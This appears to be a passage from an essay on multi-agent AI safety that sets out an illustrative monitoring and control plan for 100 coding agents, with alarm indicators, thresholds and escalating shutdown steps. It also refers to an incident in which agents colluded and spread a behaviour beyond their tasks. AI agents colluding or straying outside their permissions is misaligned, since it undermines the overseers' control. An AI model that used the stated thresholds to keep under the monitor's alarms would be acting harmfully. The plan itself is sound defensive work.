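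Organic computing offers a way to detect and influence collective patterns, but it does little to explain why agents with different owners might have reason to harm one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, starts with that question. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate, from conflict and from collusion, in which they cooperate when they should not. It also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security. The July incident was closest to collusion. An observer designed for traffic or sensors would mainly check for miscoordination and might classify such smooth cooperation as good performance.

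In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which has general abilities alone. They propose governing such groups through sandboxed markets, with audits, reputation and oversight. This resembles the Trusted Desktop Grid, where norms changed what agents gained from their behaviour. Markets suit agents that respond to prices, and would have had little influence over the July agents, some of which risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

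### An illustrative monitoring plan for 100 agents

The following plan is an untested illustration, and all its operating figures are invented. A software company runs 100 agents that correct reported faults. Eighty write corrections and 20 review them, using models from two developers. Agents may comment only on the fault they are working on.

The corridor has three conditions. No agent uses tools or files outside its permissions, no agent reads comments on another fault, and no agent can alter the records that the observer uses. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect. Every ten minutes, the observer also computes five indicators:

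| Indicator | Usual value | Alarm | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the past hour | 200 | Above 400 | A fault that affects many customers |
| Agents working on something outside their task | 2 | 8 or more | Two faults with one cause |
| Refused tool requests in the past hour | 5 | 20 or more | Wrong permissions after an update |
| Pairs of agents with nearly identical plans for different faults | 3 | 12 or more | A new standard instruction |
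| Agents sending data | 100 | Below 98 | Maintenance |

The ten-minute interval is a compromise between catching growth early and limiting false alarms. In July, the board grew from one agent to more than 50 within a few hours. If that took four hours, the number of agents doubled about every 43 minutes. At that rate, it would grow by 18 per cent in ten minutes and by 170 per cent in an hour. If an average of two agents were off task at each check, and each strayed independently, eight or more would be off task in about 0.1 per cent of checks. This would cause a false alarm roughly every six days with ten-minute checks and every 38 days with hourly ones. Copies don't stray independently, so the company has to measure the real rate during two weeks of observation without intervention.

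The responses become stronger step by step:

1. If one indicator gives an alarm, a person reads the transcripts of the agents concerned, and nothing else changes.
2. If two indicators give an alarm together, or one continues for 30 minutes, the controller blocks comments between the agents concerned for an hour. They can keep working or report their task as impossible. The block expires automatically.
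3. If an agent gets past a permission or alters a record, the controller removes tool access from every copy of that model. Only a person can restore it.
4. If the observer sends no signal for five minutes, all agents continue to their next safe stopping point and pause.

A person also reads ten randomly chosen transcripts a day, because the indicators cover only patterns that someone thought of. If three agents are doing something unusual, this has a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one of them on the first day and an 80 per cent chance within five days. If 30 agents are doing so, the chance on the first day is 98 per cent.

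The company should rehearse the plan before relying on it. Someone gives one agent a harmless habit, such as ending each comment with the word "heron", and encourages it to pass the habit on. The company then counts how many agents adopt the habit before the alarm and how many after the block. As in the forest network, the company also repeats the test with blocks at fixed times to find out whether it needs the observer.

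The person on call must be allowed to stop the group without asking permission. Pausing the 80 writers for half an hour loses 40 of their 57,600 working hours in a month, or 0.07 per cent, so the company can tolerate many mistaken stops. A hospital whose agents schedule emergency operations could not tolerate that many, and would need people ready to take over before it adopted the same rule.
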